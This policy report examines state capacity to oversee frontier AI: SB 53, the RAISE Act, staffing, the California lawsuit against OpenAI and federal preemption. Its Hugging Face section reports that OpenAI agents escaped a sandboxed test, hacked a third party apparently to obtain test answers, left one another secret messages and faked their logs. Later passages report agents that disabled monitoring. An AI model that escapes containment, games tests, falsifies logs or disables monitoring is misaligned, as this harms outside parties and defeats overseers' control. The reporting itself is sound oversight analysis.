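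A job's location can make recruiting easier or harder. Sacramento is about two hours by road from San Francisco, so California can recruit evaluators who already live near the AI companies. Someone who has settled in Washington or near NIST's campus in Maryland would have to move across the country. New York City has a large technology workforce, but the job's $4,000 location supplement would cover little of the city's high housing costs.

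Job security matters more than usual to people the federal government has just dismissed. The New York appointee can be let go at any time, and California gets a new governor in January 2027 who may care less about frontier AI. Xavier Becerra's promise to act quickly on California's proposals should reassure applicants there.

A specialist who moves to a state government may also lose access to classified work, such as the federal process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. A former CAISI employee could use her skills at Cal OES but could not take classified test results with her. Some state emergency officials hold federal security clearances, but federal agencies decide what to show them.

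State jobs have their own attractions. A specialist at Cal OES may get to read developers' confidential summaries of internal-use risks, and Chen said he looked forward to working with developers on these assessments. CCST's chief executive, Julianne McCall, said that many outstanding candidates had applied for the two posts. She gave no number and has an interest in promoting the programme, but her account suggests that having too few posts may be a bigger constraint than having too few willing people.

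### Could state jobs weaken CAISI?

A state that hires from CAISI could do more harm than good. CAISI is small and has already lost staff, so losing two or three more good evaluators would hurt it. Those evaluators would probably be less useful in a state office, which has no testing agreements with developers and little equipment. The country would have the same number of experts in public service but less ability to test models.

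The effect of a state hiring a federal expert depends on what she would have done otherwise. A state job keeps an evaluator's expertise in public service if she was about to join an AI company, but only moves it from one government to another if she would have stayed at CAISI. States could reduce the risk of drawing staff away from CAISI by recruiting people who have already left, or by hiring from universities and non-profits, as California did with Chen. Even hiring from outside government involves some competition with CAISI, since Chen could have gone there instead.

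So far there is no evidence that states are drawing staff away from CAISI. It lost two directors in 2026, and neither is known to have gone to a state. The administration's own decisions and the appeal of jobs at AI companies look like much bigger threats to its staffing. California could start hiring from CAISI if it adopts the November proposals, because it would need more technical staff of its own. But a draft bill in Congress would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget, and CAISI might then start hiring people away from the states.

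### What happened in public health

California has recruited senior federal experts faster in public health than in AI policy. In December 2025, Governor Newsom launched the Public Health Network Innovation Exchange (PHNIX) and brought in Susan Monarez, former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Debra Houry, the agency's former chief medical officer.

Monarez and Houry were advising California less than four months after leaving the CDC over disputes with the administration. Trump officials fired Monarez in August 2025, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. She told Congress that she had refused to endorse vaccine recommendations that weren't backed by science, while Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said she had told him she was untrustworthy (Austin 2025, *Gavin Newsom hires former CDC officials to work as public health consultants*). Houry,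 who had spent 11 years at the agency, resigned in protest at Monarez's firing (NOTUS, *Newsom Hires Former CDC Officials to Run New Public Health Network*).

These federal experts did move to a state because of a federal retreat, but in a more limited role than some headlines implied. NOTUS described the two as running the network, but Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces top former CDC officials to lead public health innovation* (2025) says the state hired them "to consult". Monarez was to build partnerships with companies and universities that could improve disease monitoring, and Houry was to connect existing public health alliances. The announcement gives neither their hours nor the length of their contracts.

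Two other senior CDC officials, Demetre Daskalakis and Dan Jernigan, resigned in the same week as Houry, according to KQED, but neither was on the team that Newsom announced. The third expert on the team, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, ran her own public health publication. Even here, California took on a few prominent advisers and did not recreate the CDC's scientific staff. Newsom denied that he was creating a "shadow CDC", according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom denies creating ‘shadow CDC’ with ‘dream team’ new hires*.

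The recruitment also drew criticism from Tony Strickland, a Republican state senator, who told Austin that it showed Newsom putting his national ambitions ahead of California's problems. A governor who hires a president's critics can expect this complaint, however qualified they are.

California's main advantage in public health was that the experts could join an existing health department, which had long employed epidemiologists and tracked disease. The department could also connect them with an alliance formed three months earlier with Washington and Oregon. A second alliance linked 15 states. When Kelly left the AI Safety Institute, California had no law on frontier developers, no incident reports to review and no equivalent office in another state to work with.

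## How well can the state offices do the work?

So far, the states have been better at suing AI companies than at getting early warning from them. California's own officials say SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the best-known AI incident of the law's first year. Four months after the incident, the Attorney General sued the company under much older laws. New York's and Illinois's offices have no record yet because their laws aren't in force.

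### SB 53's first year

Cal OES started slowly. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* noted early in the law's first year that the office hadn't released its official reporting system, so companies had to use the contact details on its website. Cal OES now has a secure portal, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers use the portal to report incidents and file their summaries of internal-use risks, and members of the public can also report incidents. The state's cybersecurity centre is a sensible place to send reports about hacking, but it is less clearly suited to reports about biological weapons.

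Both kinds of document are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether developers have filed them. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Cal OES's first annual report, due on 1 January 2027, may answer part of the question. The state's register of agency reports (Cal OES, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) showed no filing in August 2026. Until the report appears, the public can't know how many incidents developers have reported. Even then it may not settle much, because it will give only anonymised totals, and the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, doesn't require it to say how many companies sent internal-use summaries. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious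 happened, that the definition of an incident is too narrow or that companies broke the law.

Safety frameworks and transparency reports are public, but SB 53 doesn't expressly assign any office to read them. Cal OES says on its website that some developers don't report consistently enough, but doesn't name them. Two outside assessments give some idea of how open the companies are, though neither measures compliance with SB 53.

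According to CalMatters, a Stanford University group that tracks transparency in the industry found shortly before the law took effect that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents. The group also found that the average transparency score had fallen over the previous year.

The second is the AI Safety Index, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. A recent edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the change to its framework and the reasons for it.

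### Was the Hugging Face hack reportable?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of their safeguards and put them in an environment that should have had no internet access. Hundreds of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

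Later that month, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that the hack was arguably not reportable under the three states' shared definition of a critical safety incident. The table sets out the four kinds of incident.

| Kind of critical safety incident | The Hugging Face hack | Reportable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or injury | Injured nobody | No |
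| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far less than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was injured | No |
| Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls | The agents hid some of what they did | Arguable |

An incident must meet three conditions to count as the fourth kind. First, the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In late August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the hack. Mission Local reports that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the case for deception much stronger.

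Second, the deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company. KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion.

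The third condition is the hardest to meet. The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and Arnold and Llerena point out that the hack did limited financial damage and was far from causing mass casualties. But agents that escape, attack a stranger and falsify their logs have arguably shown most of the behaviour a catastrophe would require. A company's lawyers could defend either reading. Since the developer decides first whether to report, a doubtful case may well go unreported.

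Cal OES took the narrow view. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its homeland security division, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He said this before METR and Redwood published their evidence about the logs. A spokesperson later defended the law to Mission Local, saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

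Suppose the hack had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on 21 July, the day of its announcement. The table shows what would have followed in California, and in New York if the RAISE Act had already been in force.

| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report due | 5 August | 24 July |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Required contents | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | The same |
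| What the recipient could do | Review it and pass it to the Attorney General, other state bodies or the federal government | Review it, consider sending it to the Attorney General and write a rule requiring more details in future |

Neither office could have stopped the attack, which Hugging Face had already shut down. They also could not have ordered OpenAI to suspend its tests or hand over the agents' logs. Cal OES might have learned less from a report with the required contents than from OpenAI's public announcement. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed to know, including how secure the test environment was, how OpenAI detected the breach and when it planned to restart testing. They argue that regulators need investigative powers because nobody can list all the right questions before an incident.

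METR and Redwood looked into some of these matters, but on OpenAI's terms. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked.

Reports of earlier incidents would have been more useful. According to Mission Local, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. The state alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. With reports of those two incidents, Cal OES could have questioned OpenAI before the agents reached Hugging Face. But a company can't report incidents it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

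A more recent case looks closer to the statutory definition, whose fourth category concerns getting around a developer's monitoring. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI may have reported this to Cal OES, but any such report would be confidential.

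### Why Newsom asked for a wider definition

In an order of 18 September, Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on extending the definition to losses of control "such as the Hugging Face attack", as Random Lengths News put it. The immediate reason was that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins by their agents, and SB 53 covered none of them. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also mentions growing public alarm and Newsom's likely run for president in 2028.

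OpenAI, which had fought SB 53, also wanted a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing that bill. Khanna thinks the federal government should regulate AI instead.

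Under SB 53, a company may have to establish that its model was deceptive, and that the risk of a catastrophe rose, before it must tell anyone. The best argument for a wider definition is that an investigation is supposed to answer those questions after the event is reported. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is likely to change what officials believe about the risks, for instance because it was unexpected or revealed a security failure.

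A wider definition would also mean more work. OpenAI has told the Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. But if only a third were reportable, Cal OES would still have more than 25 technical reports to assess from one company. Its only known specialist on AI incidents is an adviser on loan from a non-profit.

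California's proposal of November 2026 would widen the definition and shorten the deadline to 48 hours. Arnold and Llerena recommend more flexibility. They think companies could take longer to report many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face hack, and could submit some information in periodic or combined reports. When speed matters, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later. This would suit a small office better because officials could save urgent attention for ongoing incidents. Singer and colleagues say that how California sorts incident reports is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risk for years. Singer's co-author Michael Chen is now the adviser at Cal OES.

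### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta had stronger legal powers than Cal OES. He opened a formal investigation of the hack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The suit makes two claims, neither under SB 53. The first is that OpenAI's conduct, including misleading statements about the safety of its testing, broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a whole community. This lets Bonta sue over the hack without first proving that it was a critical safety incident.

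The older law has much lower penalties than SB 53. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the judge counted a separate violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests models, or to give up profits, would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

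SB 53 could still become part of the dispute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework. Much would depend on whether the policies OpenAI allegedly ignored were part of that framework.

Bonta's investigation has already produced information that no incident report had made public, including OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control. But he accuses the company of stonewalling. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, telling CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had worked constructively with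 Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had found. No court has ruled on the claims.

The complaint names eight of Bonta's lawyers, so California can put together a legal team for a case like this. Its technical support is harder to judge. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta announced plans in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". If a court orders OpenAI to produce test logs, the office will need such people to read them.

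Private groups can't sue a developer for violating SB 53, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, so four advocacy groups also made a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking that law. The groups cite incidents in which AI agents allegedly tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian health database and sent false information to the Philadelphia police.

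States without frontier laws have also acted. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, leads a group of 15 states, including Alabama, Arkansas, Texas and Utah, that is seeking information from OpenAI about the hack, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. A state can evidently question a company about a public incident without a law like SB 53, but it needs such a law to learn about incidents that companies would rather keep quiet.

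### How the states compare with CAISI and the British institute

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a lead author of the 2025 report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's practical effect would depend heavily on the resources of the agencies enforcing it. The federal testing centre, CAISI, and the UK AI Security Institute are useful comparisons because both test frontier models.

| | Cal OES | DIGIT | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
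| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | No fees from developers | $10.4 million for systems and a team, plus fees from 2027 | About $10 million a year | About eight times CAISI's budget |
| Access to unreleased models | None under SB 53 | None under the RAISE Act | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary cooperation |
| Testing | None required | Through a new university centre | Yes | Yes |
| Power to require reports | Yes | From January 2027 | No | No |

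Staff numbers are harder to compare because the headcounts are unclear, and the state offices also need different people from CAISI and the British institute. The state offices mostly read what companies write about their own tests, and a compliance officer can tell whether a company filed its summary on time. CAISI and the British institute exist to do work such as finding out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, which requires scientists, secure computers and access to the model.

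States also have little access to classified information. If a model could break into military networks, federal agencies would assess the danger and might not tell Cal OES what they found. Arnold and Llerena add that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security, and they expect the federal government to lead on it.

State officials can still use published evaluations. The British institute's findings are especially useful to them while CAISI publishes little of its own research. Evaluations can show what a model is able to do, but not whether its developer follows its own safety rules.

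CAISI lacks the states' power to require information. It can't fine a developer that declines to share a model or tell it about an accident. California can seek a penalty from a large developer that hides a reportable incident, and its Attorney General can issue subpoenas. Other federal agencies do have legal powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs.

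The states and CAISI would therefore do better if they pooled their information. If a developer reported that an agent had switched off its monitoring, CAISI's testers could try to find out whether other companies' models did the same. SB 53 lets Cal OES send incident reports to the federal government, but it gives no similar permission for internal-use summaries, which may contain the earliest signs of trouble. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict sharing these summaries.

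### What the chief information officers' survey measured

State chief information officers reported shortages of AI staff and money in their November 2026 survey. The survey mostly concerns governments' own use of AI, so those shortages are weak evidence about states' capacity for frontier oversight. Fox-Sowell reports that many of the officials in charge of such internal use also lack authority across their governments.

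A state's chief information officer might decide whether a benefits agency can use a chatbot, what data employees may give it and which supplier to buy it from, but she doesn't normally assess whether OpenAI has lost control of an agent. Her state could have an excellent policy on chatbots even if it had no power over frontier developers. A state with a strong frontier law could also lack money for its own AI projects.

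The shortages still matter to frontier oversight because the two kinds of work sometimes require the same people. California's Department of Technology, for example, looks after the state's own computer systems and has to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions.

### Will the offices last?

California isn't urgently short of money. Investment in AI has helped move the state from a deficit of several billion dollars to a surplus, according to budget projections cited in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). About half of that investment involves two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

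California's finances therefore depend partly on companies it regulates. If investors lost confidence in AI, the state might have to cut spending just as struggling developers were tempted to save money on safety. A governor might also hesitate to impose a costly rule on a company that supports the budget. So far this dependence hasn't stopped Bonta from suing OpenAI. New York's and Illinois's fees partly protect their offices from budget cuts, but Cal OES has no such income under SB 53.

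In January 2027 Xavier Becerra replaces Newsom as governor. SB 53's reporting duties are in a statute, so a new governor can't cancel them by order, as President Trump did with President Biden's. But Becerra could withdraw Newsom's executive order of September 2026. The state would then have until the start of 2028, rather than May 2027, to publish its criteria for approving independent verifiers.

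A governor can also weaken an office without changing the law. California's governor can dismiss the director of Cal OES and many other senior officials at any time. A new director could leave posts empty, let the agreement for the borrowed adviser lapse or read reports without following them up. The public might not notice for a long time, because the reports are confidential. In New York, the governor's administration can likewise dismiss at least some of DIGIT's managers at any time.

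Becerra's promises suggest that he doesn't plan to do any of this, and a change of governor can also strengthen oversight. In February 2026, Wiener said mandatory audits might return under Newsom's successor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). But Newsom's own administration proposed them before he left.

Attorneys general provide some stability in California and New York, where voters elect them separately from the governor. But elections can replace them too. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa in November, so the official leading the 15-state inquiry into the Hugging Face hack will soon leave office. Her successor will have to decide whether Iowa keeps pressing OpenAI for answers.

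## Could federal preemption undo what the states have built?

Congress could undo much of what the states have built, but President Trump can't do it alone. Since 2025 his administration has tried to override state AI laws through budget legislation, an executive order, federal agencies and the courts, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act still stand. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have displaced most of both laws. One of its two sponsors is now rewriting it so that stricter state rules would survive.

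### The 2025 moratorium

The first and broadest attempt came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget package. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. States could have kept laws that made it easier to develop or use AI.

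The moratorium would have applied to state laws on biased hiring tools as well as frontier models, and it contained no federal rules to replace them. No state had a frontier law in force at the time, so the states would have lost the power to enforce such laws before they had used it.

Supporters shortened the proposed moratorium to five years, but Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The administration also failed to get preemption into a second bill that year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

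### What an executive order can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state law, because it isn't a statute and only Congress can pass one. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation, but only if Congress has given it the power to make that regulation.

The order therefore told agencies to pressure the states in other ways. The table draws on National Law Review, which described the agencies' progress in May 2026, and on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published in late November.

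| Part of the plan | How it was meant to work | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department task force | Ask courts to strike down state AI laws | Began in January 2026 |
| Commerce Department review | Identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days and refer some to the task force | Unfinished in May |
| Broadband condition | Deny some federal broadband money to states with onerous laws | Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue |
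| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement | Argue that existing federal law already overrides some state AI laws | Proposed in July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) standard | Consider a national disclosure rule that could override state ones | Unfinished in May |

The task force can win only if a judge agrees that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. That would be difficult with SB 53, because there are no federal rules for frontier developers that it could conflict with. SB 53 also treats Californian developers no better than those from other states, which makes it harder to argue that the law discriminates against interstate commerce.

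A free speech claim might have a better chance, because SB 53 makes companies publish their views on the risks of their own products. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. California could answer that a safety framework describes a company's practices and doesn't require it to take sides in a political controversy.

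The broadband condition applies to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, which Congress gave $42.5 billion to extend internet service. The order targets "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid for its new networks. A state can keep its AI law if it is willing to lose the money. It can also argue in court that a president needs permission from Congress to attach a new condition to a grant.

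The threat of losing this money puts pressure on governors and legislators, who might have to explain to rural voters why the state had put an AI law ahead of their internet service. The frontier offices don't depend on the money, so losing it would not directly hurt them.

The FCC's disclosure standard could have overlapped most with SB 53, since both concern what AI companies must disclose. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, opposed the FCC's efforts. The agency regulates communications such as telephone and broadcasting, and it would have trouble showing that Congress also gave it authority over AI developers' safety reports.

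### The White House framework and the FTC's theory

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for the legislation it wanted from Congress. *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the White House's view that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The framework also opposed state laws that would punish a developer for what someone else did with its product.

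The White House framework would still let states enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, decide where companies may build data centres, and set rules for their own use of AI. These exceptions would save many state laws on uses of AI, but not SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The framework was only a four-page set of recommendations, so it did not override any state laws.

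On 1 July the FTC, which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. The statement is based on the argument that a state forces a company to deceive its users if it makes the company alter a model's truthful answers, for example to avoid discriminatory results. In the draft, the FTC called a law like Colorado's AI Act "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

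The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, it will mainly explain to companies how the agency interprets existing law, and a court could find that interpretation persuasive or ignore it. The theory also applies poorly to frontier laws, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate what developers must publish and report, not how models answer questions.

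### Why Colorado rewrote its law

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. Colorado replaced the act before any court had ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. The new version relies mainly on notices, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

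The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they probably weren't the only reason for it. Federal pressure has worked best on states whose leaders already had doubts, and Polis, a Democrat, had expressed reservations about the original act when he signed it. Still, the federal government got much of what it wanted in Colorado without proving its legal theory. Similarly, the White House helped stop Doug Fiefia's frontier bill in Utah with a one-sentence memo.

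The Colorado cases are the only lawsuits that Broadband Breakfast mentions in its account of a year of preemption attempts. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. That could change once New York begins collecting fees and reports in January.

### Why Congress can't close a state office

Congress has far more power over state law than the president does. It can regulate interstate commerce, which includes developing and selling AI models. If Congress preempted the RAISE Act, a developer could ignore New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, and a court would block any attempt to enforce it.

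But Congress can't order New York to close DIGIT. Under the anti-commandeering rule, the federal government may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state governments. The Supreme Court applied the rule in *Printz v. United States* (1997), holding that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), it struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting.

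Preemption clauses often look like orders to the states because they say no state may enforce certain laws. The Supreme Court explained in *Murphy* that such a clause is valid if it actually gives private parties a right to be free of those laws. Congress could give OpenAI a right not to report incidents to DIGIT, but it could not make New York dismiss the staff who would have read the reports. It could offer New York money to dismiss them, as long as the offer wasn't so large that the state had no real choice.

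### The June draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI and applied their general laws to developers.

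The Future of Privacy Forum concluded that this would probably have affected the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws most. It could also have caused disputes about other laws, because states don't always separate development from use. For example, a state could probably have required a chatbot company to warn its users, but if it had required the company to train its model differently, the company could have argued that the state was regulating development.

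The draft's own transparency and audit rules would also have expired after three years, and Congress would then have had to renew them or let the states take over again. By then the state offices might have lost their staff, and legislators might have had to pass their laws again, since the draft barred states from "continuing in effect" the laws it covered. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported.

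The 203 state legislators who wrote to Congress in June about this draft warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

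In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 9(b) would prohibit states from trying to "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in any of three areas.

| Area | What it covers | State rules at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk transparency | Disclosures to a state or the public about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries in all three states |
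| Audits and verification | Outside checks on a developer's handling of catastrophic risks, including requirements to register or provide access to a model | Illinois's yearly audits; registration in New York and Illinois |
| Incident reporting | Reports to any government body about safety or security incidents | California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois |

The bill's savings clauses, which list what preemption leaves alone, protect four kinds of state rules:

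- general laws that don't target AI developers;
- rules for the people and companies that use or deploy AI, provided these place no substantive duties on developers concerning how they develop, train, test or release models;
- rules that protect children from harm caused by AI;
- rules for the state's own purchase and use of AI.

The first clause would probably protect California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because Attorney General Rob Bonta sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to every business. California might therefore lose its law for frontier developers but keep the older laws it has used against them.

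Supporters praised the July bill for narrowing the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, welcomed its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The new clause covers fewer subjects, but it has no three-year limit, so states would be shut out of those subjects until Congress changed the law.

Lawyers could disagree about what "new" means. California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new, because they were in force before Congress acted. Developers could answer that "new" means additional to the federal duties, and that the bill forbids states from enforcing such rules as well as adopting them. The sponsors clearly meant the clause to reach existing laws, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as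 its targets. But a court would give more weight to the act's words than to a sponsor's summary, so the sponsors would be wise to make the text clearer.

The bill also leaves gaps. None of the three areas includes a power to shut down a dangerous model. California's November proposal would let state officials order a shutdown, and section 9(b) doesn't obviously forbid that. Under the bill, federal officials can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own emergency procedure, but this limit doesn't mention the states. A developer would probably argue that a state shutdown order interfered with the federal procedure. State protections for whistleblowers also seem to fall outside the three areas, since they concern how a company treats its employees.

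Timing is a more serious problem. Section 9 has no delayed effective date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill. But the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. For up to six months, developers might not have to report incidents to New York while the federal reporting system was still being set up. Congress could easily fix this by keeping state rules in force until the federal ones began.

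The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers send to the Commerce Department, and let them sue developers for breaking the federal rules. Attorneys general in states without a frontier law, such as Texas, would gain information and powers they don't have now.

This role has limits. If the US attorney general sued a developer first, the states couldn't bring their own case over the same violations while that one continued. If a state sued first, a later federal suit would put the state's case on hold. The opt-in also depends on regulations that the Commerce Department "may" write, so an administration that wanted to keep the states out could put off writing them.

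### Trahan's change to a floor

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would change the federal standard from a ceiling to a floor, preempting only state laws that are less protective. She hasn't published the full text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, and that could be difficult. The table compares New York's rules with those in the July bill, which may change in the new version.

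| Rule | New York | July bill | Which is stricter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | The same |
| Incidents that count | Loss of control only if it causes death or injury | Any loss of control of a frontier model | The July bill |
| Renewal of registration | At least every two years | Every year | The July bill |
| Fine for not registering | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day | The July bill |
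| Maximum penalty for other violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately | Depends on the case |
| Regulator can require more information by rule | Yes | Yes | Depends on the rules |

If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it could find New York's weaker and set all of it aside. If it compared them rule by rule, New York might keep some of the law's duties but lose its registration system. The choice matters less under an ordinary federal floor, because a company that meets the stricter rule usually meets the weaker one too. Trahan could avoid much of the problem by stating that a state rule survives if a company can obey both it and the federal rule.

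### What would be left of DIGIT

The three possibilities would affect the five parts of New York's capacity differently. The ceiling in this table is the July bill, and the floor is Trahan's plan as her summary describes it.

| Part of capacity | Executive action only | Ceiling | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal authority | Survives unless a court strikes it down | DIGIT loses most of it; the Attorney General could enforce the federal act | Survives where New York is stricter |
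| Staff | Survive | May stay, with much less to do | Survive |
| Information | Reports continue | New filings stop; the Attorney General could receive federal reports | Reports continue under the rules that survive |
| Money and tools | Fees continue; the state could lose broadband money | Fees probably end; the university testing centre survives | Testing centre survives; fees probably continue |
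| Working relations with developers | Continue, though companies may test the law's limits | Depend on the companies' goodwill | Continue |

Congress couldn't close DIGIT. Under a ceiling, the office would keep its employees and the reports it had already received, and it could continue its work outside the RAISE Act because Governor Kathy Hochul gave it a broader remit. But a ceiling could give New York a good reason to close the office itself. Developers' fees would probably disappear along with the duties they pay for, and the state's budget officials would soon ask why it was paying a team to apply rules it couldn't enforce.

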